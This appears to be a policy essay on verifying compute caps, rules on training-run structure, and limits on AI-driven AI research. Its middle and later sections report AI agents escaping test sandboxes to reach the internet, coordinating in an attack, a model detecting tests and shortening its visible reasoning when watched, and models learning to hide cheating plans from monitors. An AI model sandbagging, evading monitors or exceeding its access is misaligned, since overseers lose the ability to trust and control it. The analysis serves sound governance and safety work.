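Once a verifier knows how many chips a data centre has, it can add up the chip-hours available, subtract those it has confirmed as permitted work, and check whether the remainder would be enough for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the MIRI report behind the 2026 summary.

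Suppose a data centre has 50,000 H100s, which can do about 1.7 × 10²⁶ useful FLOP in 100 days. If the verifier can confirm 90 percent of the work, 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP remain unverified. The audit can then rule out a hidden run above a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not one above a cap of 10²⁵. The unverified compute also grows with time. After a year it would be about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an operator might have put all of it into one slow run.

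Companies could start keeping such accounts now. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that frontier developers regularly report how much compute goes to research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research depends on these audited reports, including limits that don't mention compute, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that no auditor monitors.

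In the logs described by Dean and Larsen (2026) in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, each entry gives a job's chip-hours along with details such as its purpose and the model involved. They concede that the basic version could not withstand a company with a strong reason to cheat, but think that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be good enough for a rule on the share of computing that goes to research, but it is much less reassuring for a per-run cap. For a company with a million H100s, 6 percent is 60,000 chips, enough for two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP every 100 days.

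A verifier has several technical methods for checking training compute without relying on the company's own logs. The methods differ widely in how much they reveal, and few are ready for use against a company determined to cheat.

| Method | State in late 2026 | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters | Tested on a single chip and in simulation | How busy the chips are, and in what rhythm |
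| Limits on connections between chips | Feasible with small changes to existing equipment | Almost nothing about code or data |
| Network monitoring | Proposals; suitable devices still to be designed or chosen | Potentially everything, unless the analysis is confidential |
| Re-running samples of the work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code, data and model parameters, inside that data centre |
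| Hardware that attests to its use | Basic versions on sale, but not secure against states | Only the conclusions, if the security holds |

Power meters are attractive because an operator can't alter the readings with software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded more than 23 hours of idling, inference and training. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unlike them. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in one of five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among inference, usually within seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

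These results are very good, but they come from one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The detector also needs accurate reference recordings. If the operator corrupts them, the detector can miss training without any sign of a problem.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a single meter on a facility's power supply could detect training, because an outside party will rarely be able to attach a probe to every chip. In ordinary pretraining, all the chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, which uses less power. The facility's power use therefore rises and falls about once a second, and the method tracks this cycle as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs within five minutes of observation, with a false-alarm rate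 of 1 percent.

Even the best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tried failed to hide at least 87 percent of runs over a full day. It also meant that small models needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same loss, so a cheat who escaped detection would still lose much of the benefit. But the study had no measurements from a real multi-chip facility, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off an alarm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April 2026, says that climate simulations and financial modelling can be hard to tell from AI training by power use alone, and recommends combining power data with other signals.

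Limits on connections between groups of chips make forbidden training impractical rather than detecting it. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can still carry answers to users, which are only text. Training across groups normally requires them to exchange updates for all the model's parameters, which comes to two terabytes per exchange for a trillion parameters at two bytes each. A verifier could install the limit and check it without seeing any code.

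Again, this works better with a higher cap, because the slow connection can't prevent a run that fits inside a single group. One group of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to do 10²⁶ FLOP by itself, but only seven and a half months to do 10²⁴.

A verifier could also tap the links between chips and compare the data they exchange with the declared work. This would give a detailed picture but would expose a company's most valuable secrets unless a trusted device did the comparison and released only the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the link between the data centre and the outside world. This would produce evidence for later checks but would not help find undeclared chips.

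Some of the strongest evidence comes from re-running samples of the training. The developer declares its code and data and saves copies of the model as training proceeds. The verifier picks a random stretch between two saved copies, repeats the training from the first and checks that the result matches the second. If 5 percent of the stretches are false, re-running 60 of them has about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 0.5 percent are false, the chance falls to 26 percent. This is why Baker and colleagues warn that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise.

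Re-running confirms that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. The verifier must also check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did, perhaps with the help of power meters. A company won't hand its model to a rival, or a government to an adversary, so the re-running would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak anything. Harack and colleagues propose building one. Scher and Thiergart say such shared infrastructure would be hard to achieve.

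Finally, chips could record their own use in a log that nobody can alter. Nvidia already sells chips with Confidential Computing, a feature that protects a program and its data from the machine's operator and could help certify which program ran. Engineers could fit existing chips with a small separate processor in a tamper-proof case, a design known as FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and report only whether they match. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

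### Telling inference from training

The central difficulty for all of these methods is that the chips that train a model can also run it. A cap on training compute has to restrict training without stopping people from running models.

Pretraining keeps updating the model's parameters, so it tends to leave traces that inference doesn't: regular fluctuations in power draw, heavy traffic between chips and changing values in memory. The June 2025 edition of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a method for monitoring memory changes could be ready in under three years. It dismisses the idea of detecting training by its higher numerical precision, which was once thought necessary, because developers have trained large models at low precision.

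Training is harder to identify when operators disguise it. Kimpson and colleagues report that one earlier classifier, which used measurements from the chips themselves, was 98 percent accurate in ordinary conditions but caught only 43 to 87 percent of the hardest cases of disguised training. Their newer detector did better, partly because it has an easier task. It only checks whether the chip is doing what the operator declared, so it needs no examples of forbidden work.

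RL weakens the distinction between training and inference. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each task and is trained on only one of them. Generation takes two FLOP per parameter for each token and training takes six, so the run uses 20 FLOP on generation for every six on training, and 77 percent of its compute is inference. A detector would be right to classify that compute as inference, because generating an attempt at a coding task is physically the same as answering a customer who asked for code.

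In an RL run of 10²⁶ FLOP, then, only about 2.3 × 10²⁵ would look like training. That part would keep about 6,700 H100s busy for 100 days, compared with 29,000 for a pretraining run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The rest could be done in another building and labelled as serving customers. Limits on connections would not prevent this, because the attempts are mostly text and the groups need new parameters only occasionally. Kimpson's recordings included fine-tuning but no RL, so they don't show how well his method would work on RL runs.

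Re-running doesn't solve this either, because it can confirm that a model produced a text but not whether the developer later trained on it. To find that out, a verifier would have to trace the outputs into the training data through company records or staff. Scher and Thiergart concentrated on pretraining and acknowledged that future agreements might have to focus on inference or later training. MIRI's draft does set a separate ceiling for later training, at 10²³ FLOP, which 29 H100s could reach in 100 days by the earlier arithmetic.

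One solution would be to build chips that can't be used for training. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI thinks a determined state might be able to train on them, so a reliable version would need features designed to prevent training. These chips would help with new data centres that only serve customers. However, they could still generate attempts for an RL run elsewhere, and they wouldn't affect the millions of ordinary AI chips already in use.

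### Could anyone hide a large stock of chips?

A big data centre is hard to hide because it produces a lot of heat. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a study of satellite images that identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size.

A 1,000-chip facility has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and an entire 100-chip facility fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records also become less useful as facilities get smaller. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, and many other businesses use that much.

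In the worked example, a run at the higher cap of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 29,000 chips. Housed together, they would make a facility nearly three times the size of the smallest that satellites can reliably find. A run at the lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP needs 290 chips, which would fit in about three containers. A cap that starts high may have to come down as methods improve. At the threefold yearly gain assumed earlier, a result that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in three years.

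Koopmanschap and Barten are cautious about the 10,000-chip figure, which comes from a single public study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building, and they can't rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Informants may be more useful than satellites for finding a site that size, because people would have to build, power and staff it. A site with 290 chips needs far fewer people who could report it.

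### Training spread over several sites

A forbidden training run could also be spread across several sites. In standard pretraining, chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. With newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. The sites communicate much less often, and they can compress the data they send. Rahman estimates that these methods can reduce the necessary connection speed by a factor of thousands, to that of a household internet connection.

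Rahman modelled what it would cost to exceed various compute caps using only sites with the equivalent of 16 H100s or fewer, the level above which MIRI's draft would require registration. In the model, the hardware cost $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. A small company could therefore afford to break a cap of 10²⁴, while only states and the largest companies could do so at 10²⁶.

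The most expensive run would also be a poor use of the money. Small sites don't have enough memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model no better than one from a well-planned run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a single data centre. These figures are extrapolations, since the largest published run that used this approach trained a model with about 73 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of 10²⁶.

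A few medium-sized sites may be a greater concern than thousands of tiny ones. Scher and Thiergart give the example of sites with 5,000 chips. Six of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 100 days if little efficiency were lost, and each would draw about 5 MW, half the level at which satellite detection is reliable. Harack and colleagues assume, to be on the safe side, that splitting a run this way loses almost no efficiency. Rahman's figures suggest that this is too pessimistic for thousands of small sites, but it is probably close to right for a handful of larger ones with good connections.

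Regulators can respond by tracking chips as well as buildings. A split run is less efficient, so it needs more chips in total, and a good registry makes it harder to obtain them unnoticed. Rahman would also require owners to register clusters with a lot of memory, even slow ones, because memory determines how large a model a cluster can train. He would combine this with whistleblower programmes and surprise inspections, but expects little from monitoring internet traffic.

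The law can treat several sites as one. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a US Commerce Department export rule, issued in November 2026, that does this for "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. The rule requires a licence when data centres will give certain foreign companies, including Chinese ones, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, which could complete a training run of roughly 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. The rule is unrelated to any agreement to slow AI, but a compute cap could use the same definition of linked data centres. It would still be difficult to find out which sites are linked.

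### Where the main studies disagree

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs and data centres. It sorts them into three groups: those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its permission, and those that need special rules about hardware. Later estimates of how soon these methods could work seem at first to conflict.

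Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful. They think verification of many agreements is likely to be feasible even if governments need it very soon, although most of the methods they list require years of research. Baker and colleagues take a position between these two. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, of which three use technical devices and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work). The human layers need relatively little preparation, but states could probably get round the technical ones until researchers solve a long list of problems.

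Much of the disagreement is about how much intrusion states would accept. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement may have to cover even secret military and intelligence uses of AI, and they look for verification methods that would protect those secrets. Inspectors with unrestricted access could verify a good deal today, but few governments would give a rival's inspectors that access. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation to explore how far verification between the two countries could go.

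A domestic cap would be easier to verify. The regulator has legal powers over the companies it checks, and MIRI notes that domestic companies are generally less willing to break the law than a hostile state would be. If the cap were high and applied to a few known developers, audited logs and chip counts might well be enough, at least for pretraining.

Koopmanschap and Barten are most confident about controlling chips that verifiers have already found. They consider this technically achievable today because inspectors can cut the power if every other check fails. Cutting the power would work for a halt to AI development, but it is much less useful for pacing, which is supposed to let companies keep serving customers and training within the limit. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, similarly writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty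 to pause training, if signed today, would probably mean shutting data centres down until better tools were ready. An international cap that leaves the data centres running needs those tools from the start.

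## What would it mean to limit how training runs are structured?

There is no agreed definition of a limit on the "nature and structure of training runs", the second item on the list that Holland & Knight drew from Amodei's September essay. A compute cap has a unit of measurement, but Amodei has offered neither a unit nor a draft rule for this limit. His five principles for legislation cover whether a run may begin or continue, not how a developer conducts it.

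Limits on how training runs are structured could cover when a developer may start a run, at what points it must stop for tests, how much reinforcement learning it may do and on which tasks, and how it may score a model's work. Several of these rules would make training safer without slowing it much. The best evidence of what is practical comes from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their own training.

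### The pauses and delays of 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face in July, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. A Chinese news report, 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), infers that the pause must have begun by about 4 August. OpenAI had already resumed that training under tighter controls when it announced the pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*.

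The company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, with no timetable. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode on ways to slow AI, says the hold lasted a few weeks. Altman said the reason was that progress had become extremely rapid. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that he thought the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but said OpenAI would act alone in the meantime.

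Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A month later it said it had paused its higher-risk RL environments (the simulated settings in which models attempt tasks) for several weeks. Most had restarted, but some still needed a manual review or a better monitoring program, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), a Russian technology news report. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) points out that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safety guardrails.

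The delay to pretraining came in November. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will postpone the run again if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January. The company has already moved dozens of technical staff to that work, mainly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others.

| Company | What it held back | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
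| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks in late July and August | To harden research environments and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | A few weeks; still on hold on 18 August | To gather evidence of alignment from smaller runs first |
| OpenAI | Astra work that fell short of stricter controls | From 7 August until each job met them | Astra's possible "Critical" hacking ability |
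| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks; most running again by 31 August | Unauthorised actions by Claude models |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January 2027 | To protect the model's parameters and improve alignment |

In every case the company chose the scope itself and decided when it had done enough. The pauses therefore show that a frontier developer can interrupt training and stay in business, but they are weak evidence of how it would behave under a rule it disliked.

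### Rules on when a run may start

A rule on start dates addresses the risk that a developer will create a model before being able to secure or control it. Someone can steal the model's parameters once pretraining has produced them, so it makes sense to have security in place before pretraining starts.

The delay slows progress by less than its full length, because research continues in the meantime. At the growth rates used earlier (threefold a year from better methods, 15-fold a year in all), six weeks of research would make the postponed run about 14 percent more efficient, which recovers roughly two and a half of the six weeks. If the company also used the time to install more chips, it could recover the rest.

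A rule could instead set a minimum gap between runs, but without a cap on compute, a longer gap would mean a larger jump from one model to the next. If a developer's effective compute follows the trend of growing 15-fold a year, starting a run every six months gives each model about four times the effective compute of the last. If the developer has to wait a year, the jump is 15-fold. Safety researchers would have longer to study each model, but the next one would be much less familiar.

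The obvious substitute for pretraining is more reinforcement learning (RL) on an existing model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, two weeks after telling investors about the pretraining delay. A rule on pretraining would have to count later training stages as well, or it would mostly shift companies' effort to those stages.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic, makes the more basic objection that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The post concedes that something probably did move, because the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there carries legal risk.

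That is decent evidence of a delay but poor evidence of its length, because a company that sets its own planned date can choose an early one to make the delay look longer. A binding rule would have to measure the delay from something outsiders can observe, such as the release of the previous model, or require developers to register a run months in advance.

### Stops for testing

Fixed stops are meant to catch a dangerous ability that appears unnoticed partway through a run. OpenAI's early safety policy had a version of this, requiring tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a fourfold increase between tests.

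The spacing between tests matters because some abilities develop quickly as compute grows. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A change that affects the risk could plausibly occur within a threefold increase, and a developer that tests at every fourfold increase might miss it.

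Suppose a 100-day run ends with ten times the effective compute of the developer's previous model. It reaches twice the previous model's level on day 20, four times on day 40 and eight times on day 80. With a two-week stop at each doubling, the run takes 142 days. If the rule requires a stop only at each fourfold increase, the run stops once, on day 40, and effective compute then grows by a factor of 2.5 before the end.

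The developer loses those weeks only if it has to wait for the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that they typically included tests during training and set conditions for halting development. A company can meet a commitment to test during training by testing a saved copy of the model while the run continues, which causes no delay unless the test finds a problem. Even if the run stops, the company can use the chips for other work, as OpenAI did with smaller training runs while its largest one was on hold.

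OpenAI has also introduced pauses triggered by alarms. Classifiers (programs trained to recognise suspicious patterns) check activity inside the model at every token it writes and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring takes extra compute equal to about 20 percent of the inference it monitors, though this varies between jobs. In the earlier example of an RL run that was 77 percent inference, that would add 15 percent to the run's compute, equivalent to less than three weeks of progress at recent rates. Because the safeguard takes so little extra compute, it does very little to slow AI progress.

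Stopping a training run for tests is only as useful as the tests themselves. Rodriguez reports that Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A rule would need to specify what happens when the results are inconclusive, because that may well be the usual outcome.

### Limits on reinforcement learning

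Models learn to act through reinforcement learning (RL), which carries two risks. The model may learn to cheat the grader instead of doing the task. It can also do harm before training is finished, because it runs code and uses tools while it learns.

A limit on the amount of reinforcement learning (RL) could slow progress a lot, since much of the improvement between 2023 and 2025 came from later stages of training. But it is hard to find a reliable unit for measuring RL. Hours of training would be a poor measure, because AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, mastered chess in four hours, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

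A limit on RL measured in FLOP depends on what counts as RL. Transformer describes how an AI system can write a large supply of mathematics problems, keep only the correct answers, and use them as training data for future models. This has the main elements of RL, because a model makes attempts, a program scores them, and the good ones shape a later model's parameters. Formally, though, the final step is ordinary training on text. Developers could also get around the limit through distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of one that has already undergone RL. To close these gaps, a rule would have to cover any training on attempts that a grader has selected, which includes a good deal of routine data cleaning.

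Regulators could instead restrict particular kinds of RL, such as training on long autonomous tasks. An agent that works for days has more opportunities to gain access it shouldn't have, and people can't read everything it does. A limit on task length would probably be expensive for developers, since customers pay for long jobs and AI research consists of them. Developers would respond by training on short tasks and chaining them together with software. It isn't clear how much capability they would lose.

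An agreement could also limit how many copies of a model may work together during training. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged messages and coordinated, which no one would see in tests of a single copy. The limit would interfere little with tasks that one agent can do alone, but more with work that developers want to divide among many.

A ban on live internet access during training would burden developers less than either of the previous limits, because a model can still learn most of what it needs from saved copies of websites and simulated services. But in most of the incidents where models got online, companies had already meant to prevent access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in the three incidents the company disclosed in July, the models got online because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. OpenAI's agents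 exploited a previously unknown bug, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. Testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet in only one case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August.

All of these happened in tests, but RL depends on the same kind of sandbox. A useful rule would therefore set a containment standard and require proof that it is met. The standard might include measures like Anthropic's. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company moved high-risk sandboxes to stronger isolation and began to block outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also had staff tell unreleased models to try to escape, so that it could find the weaknesses first.

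For a time OpenAI went further and stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any job that could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It later restored a restricted way to run code and assessed jobs individually before letting them resume. A permanent ban this broad would come close to banning RL for programming, because a model needs to run its programs to find out whether they work. Even the narrower standards required substantial engineering work and significantly delayed frontier research, according to Help Net Security. So containment rules do slow a company down, but mostly while it is adapting to them.

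### Protecting a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, that often reveal what it is trying to do, including when it plans to cheat. Reading these steps is one of the few direct ways to check on an agent, and careless training can make them unreliable.

If the grader in an RL run sees a model's reasoning and marks it down for writing "I'll fake the test result", the model can improve its score either by no longer faking results or by faking them without saying so. Training doesn't distinguish between the two, and the second may be easier to learn. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI found in its own research in 2025 that models that were aware of the monitoring could learn to keep their plans out of the text.

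The proposed rule would therefore let automated graders see a model's actions and final answer but not its chain of thought. People and monitoring programs could still read it, provided what they find doesn't affect the score. OpenAI now rewards models for safe behaviour and is trying to train out deception. It could continue to do both under this rule as long as the reward depends on what the model does.

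This rule would hardly slow capability growth, since graders can judge most tasks by their results, but it would keep a safety tool working. It is probably the easiest rule on method for companies to accept, because each company benefits from being able to read its own models.

A rule against grading a model's reasoning is also easy to get round, sometimes by accident. A developer could train a new model on older transcripts after removing those with alarming reasoning. No grader would have scored the reasoning, but the new model would learn only from examples where the reasoning looks innocent. Engineers could have the same effect by repeatedly adjusting an environment until the monitor stopped raising alarms. Some of the problem arises even without a grader. When the testers told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote much less of it, according to Rodriguez.

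### Safety cases as a condition for training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and define them in terms of a decision to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea before deployment. It says that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, which includes training and fine-tuning, as well as to deploy.

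A rule could require a safety case before each frontier RL run. The developer would have to argue something like this:

1. The model is unlikely to attempt anything seriously harmful during the run, because smaller runs with the same tasks and graders showed no sign of it.
2. If it does attempt something, it can't get out of its environment, because people and other models have tried to break out and failed.
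3. If it gets out anyway, monitoring will notice and staff will stop the run in time.
4. Nobody can steal the resulting parameters.

A reviewer would then look for the weakest step. OpenAI collected some evidence of this kind in August, while its largest run was on hold. It did smaller training runs to observe how the model behaved and check its safeguards, and wanted more evidence of alignment before it went ahead.

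Such a requirement would take almost no time for a developer with enough evidence to make a convincing case, but a developer without it might wait for years. That is attractive if the aim is for safety work to keep up, but it makes the delay impossible to predict. It also gives a confident company a strong incentive to write a persuasive document quickly.

The first step is the hardest to defend, because the case concerns a model that doesn't exist yet. Evidence from smaller runs may not carry over, particularly if the larger model is better at recognising tests. The other steps don't depend on the model's good intentions, so a cautious reviewer would put more weight on them, though they get harder to support as models become better at hacking.

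Existing law offers little to build on. OpenAI's framework for complying with Californian and European rules applies its risk assessments to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so it doesn't cover a run that is about to start. The document a company writes for a regulator also may not be the one it follows. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and expects companies to make one submission for the law and another "for real" where they need to. Evaluators who work inside the company might notice a gap between the two, if they have enough access.

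Developers could avoid the requirement by not labelling a run "frontier", or by splitting it into several runs that each look small. Defining a frontier run by the finished model's total training, as for a compute cap, would prevent most of this.

### Why fixed rules on method go out of date

Training rules written in 2022 would have focused on pretraining, because that was how models improved, and would have missed the shift to RL and reasoning. A detailed rule about RL written now could become outdated in the same way. In three years, developers may train agents by some other method, perhaps without a separate RL stage.

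The rule on written reasoning could become outdated even sooner, because it assumes that models reason in text. Researchers are working on models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers, which people can't read. A developer that switched to such a design would comply with the rule but defeat its purpose. To prevent that, the rule would have to require readable reasoning, which would prohibit a whole family of designs.

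Rules on method can also block improvements in safety. Some researchers favour graders that score each step of a model's reasoning, because they think rewarding only results gives more encouragement to cheating. A strict ban on letting graders see the reasoning would outlaw this approach even for mathematics, where it may be the safer choice. Nobody yet knows enough about training to be confident which methods will look dangerous in five years, and a mistake written into a treaty would be especially hard to correct.

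The reply is that stops and safety cases don't depend on the training method. If a rule requires a developer to show adequate containment before making a model much more capable, it applies equally to RL and to whatever replaces it. The developer chooses the method and has to defend it. This fits AI Futures Project's definition of pacing, which leaves open how developers reach a given level of capability.

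I find the reply mostly convincing for safety cases and somewhat less so for fixed stops.

A stop still needs a trigger. If the trigger is a doubling of training compute, a better method can produce a large jump in capability between two stops. If it is a doubling of effective compute, someone has to estimate how much the new method has helped, and only the developer has the data to do that.

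## What would a limit on using AI to improve AI restrict?

Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on later models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Both the policy and the proposed law exempt safety work.

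A waiting period restricts which model a company may use for research, and when. Other rules could restrict how much of the research AI does, or how much compute it uses for that work. Some of these rules would affect a company's daily work, while others would have no effect until models are much more capable.

### From code completion to a model that builds its successor

In the mildest form of AI-driven AI research, a model finishes a line of code that an engineer has begun. A more capable agent can make a whole change that the engineer describes. A researcher can also give an agent an experiment, which it runs for hours or days before reporting back. With more autonomy, agents choose the experiments and people supervise. The most extreme form is full recursive self-improvement, with no human involved.

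Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress think tank, divide the skills involved in AI research into software engineering and "research taste", which means judging which experiments are worth trying. They think models are improving quickly at both, though the evidence on taste is less clear. In one project at Anthropic, models proposed and tested their own ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time.

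At Anthropic, AI still works mostly as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remain in control of the research, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

The table shows how four possible rules would treat each degree of automation.

| What AI does | Ban on full self-improvement | Human approval of research decisions | Ceiling on compute for AI researchers | Waiting period |
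|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes lines of code | Allowed | Allowed | Uses little of the allowance | Older models only, until the wait ends |
| Makes changes an engineer describes | Allowed | Allowed | Uses some | Same |
| Runs experiments a researcher designed | Allowed | Allowed | Uses a lot | Same |
| Chooses and runs experiments under supervision | Allowed | Allowed if a person approves each choice | Uses a lot | Same |
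| Builds its successor unaided | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed within the ceiling | Same |

Neither a compute ceiling nor a waiting period would forbid full recursive self-improvement. After the waiting period, a model could legally build its successor without human help unless another rule prohibited it.

### What each rule would ask of a company

A ban on full recursive self-improvement would be the easiest rule for companies to accept today. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei calls the practice "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" and says current AI can't do it but may be able to in the near future. But if "full" means that no human takes part, a company could comply by having one employee approve the project once a week.

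Such a ban would also take effect very late. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument did not account for a possible large acceleration before AI research is fully automated. A law that prohibited only full automation would not restrict such an acceleration. The Casar–Sanders bill would instead ban superintelligent AI itself, whether humans or AI built it.

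Required human approval would take effect earlier and could slow research considerably. If agents propose 1,000 experiments a day and a proper review takes 20 minutes, the company needs about 42 people reviewing for eight hours a day. If the next model proposes 5,000 a day, the company needs more than 200 reviewers or must leave most of the ideas untested.

A company in that position would be tempted to approve experiments in large batches, or to let another model summarise them for the reviewer. The rule would work better if it covered only important decisions, such as changes to the training method for the next frontier model, because people could review those properly. But agents would then be free to run the small experiments where researchers try out most new ideas.

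A ceiling on compute for running AI agents as researchers would limit how many copies of a model can do research at once and how long each can spend reasoning. At least one company already records a similar figure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, lists Anthropic's spending on running agents among the data METR received. But a fixed ceiling loosens over time, as a cap on training compute does. If the compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls to a third in a year, the same ceiling allows three times as much research. An inspector would also have to separate the compute used for the agents' reasoning from the compute used for the experiments they launch and for the attempts that models generate in RL.

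The waiting period doesn't depend on most of these definitions. An inspector only needs to decide whether a particular model worked on its successors before a particular date, not how autonomous an agent is or who made a research decision. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and wants it to give people time to study a new model before that model helps build the next one.

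Anthropic's own rule and the proposed law also differ in which models they cover and who can change the wait. The company's 14-day wait applies to each model that advances the frontier, while the legal wait would apply only to a "much more capable" model. A qualified agency could extend the legal wait, but Anthropic sets its own. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments that it may not keep permanently. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he has also said Anthropic may lengthen the 14 days.

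### How the feedback loop works

The waiting period is meant to slow a feedback loop. A new model helps researchers find better training methods, those methods produce a more capable model sooner, and that model speeds up the research again.

When AI helps improve AI, progress accelerates only if research speed grows faster than the amount of research each new generation requires. Suppose research with each model is 1.5 times as fast as with the previous one, but each generation takes 1.3 times as much research as the last because the easy improvements are gone. The time between generations is then multiplied by 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.87, so each gap is 13 percent shorter than the one before. If each model makes research only 1.1 times as fast, the factor is 1.18 and the gaps grow longer, even though AI is still helping.

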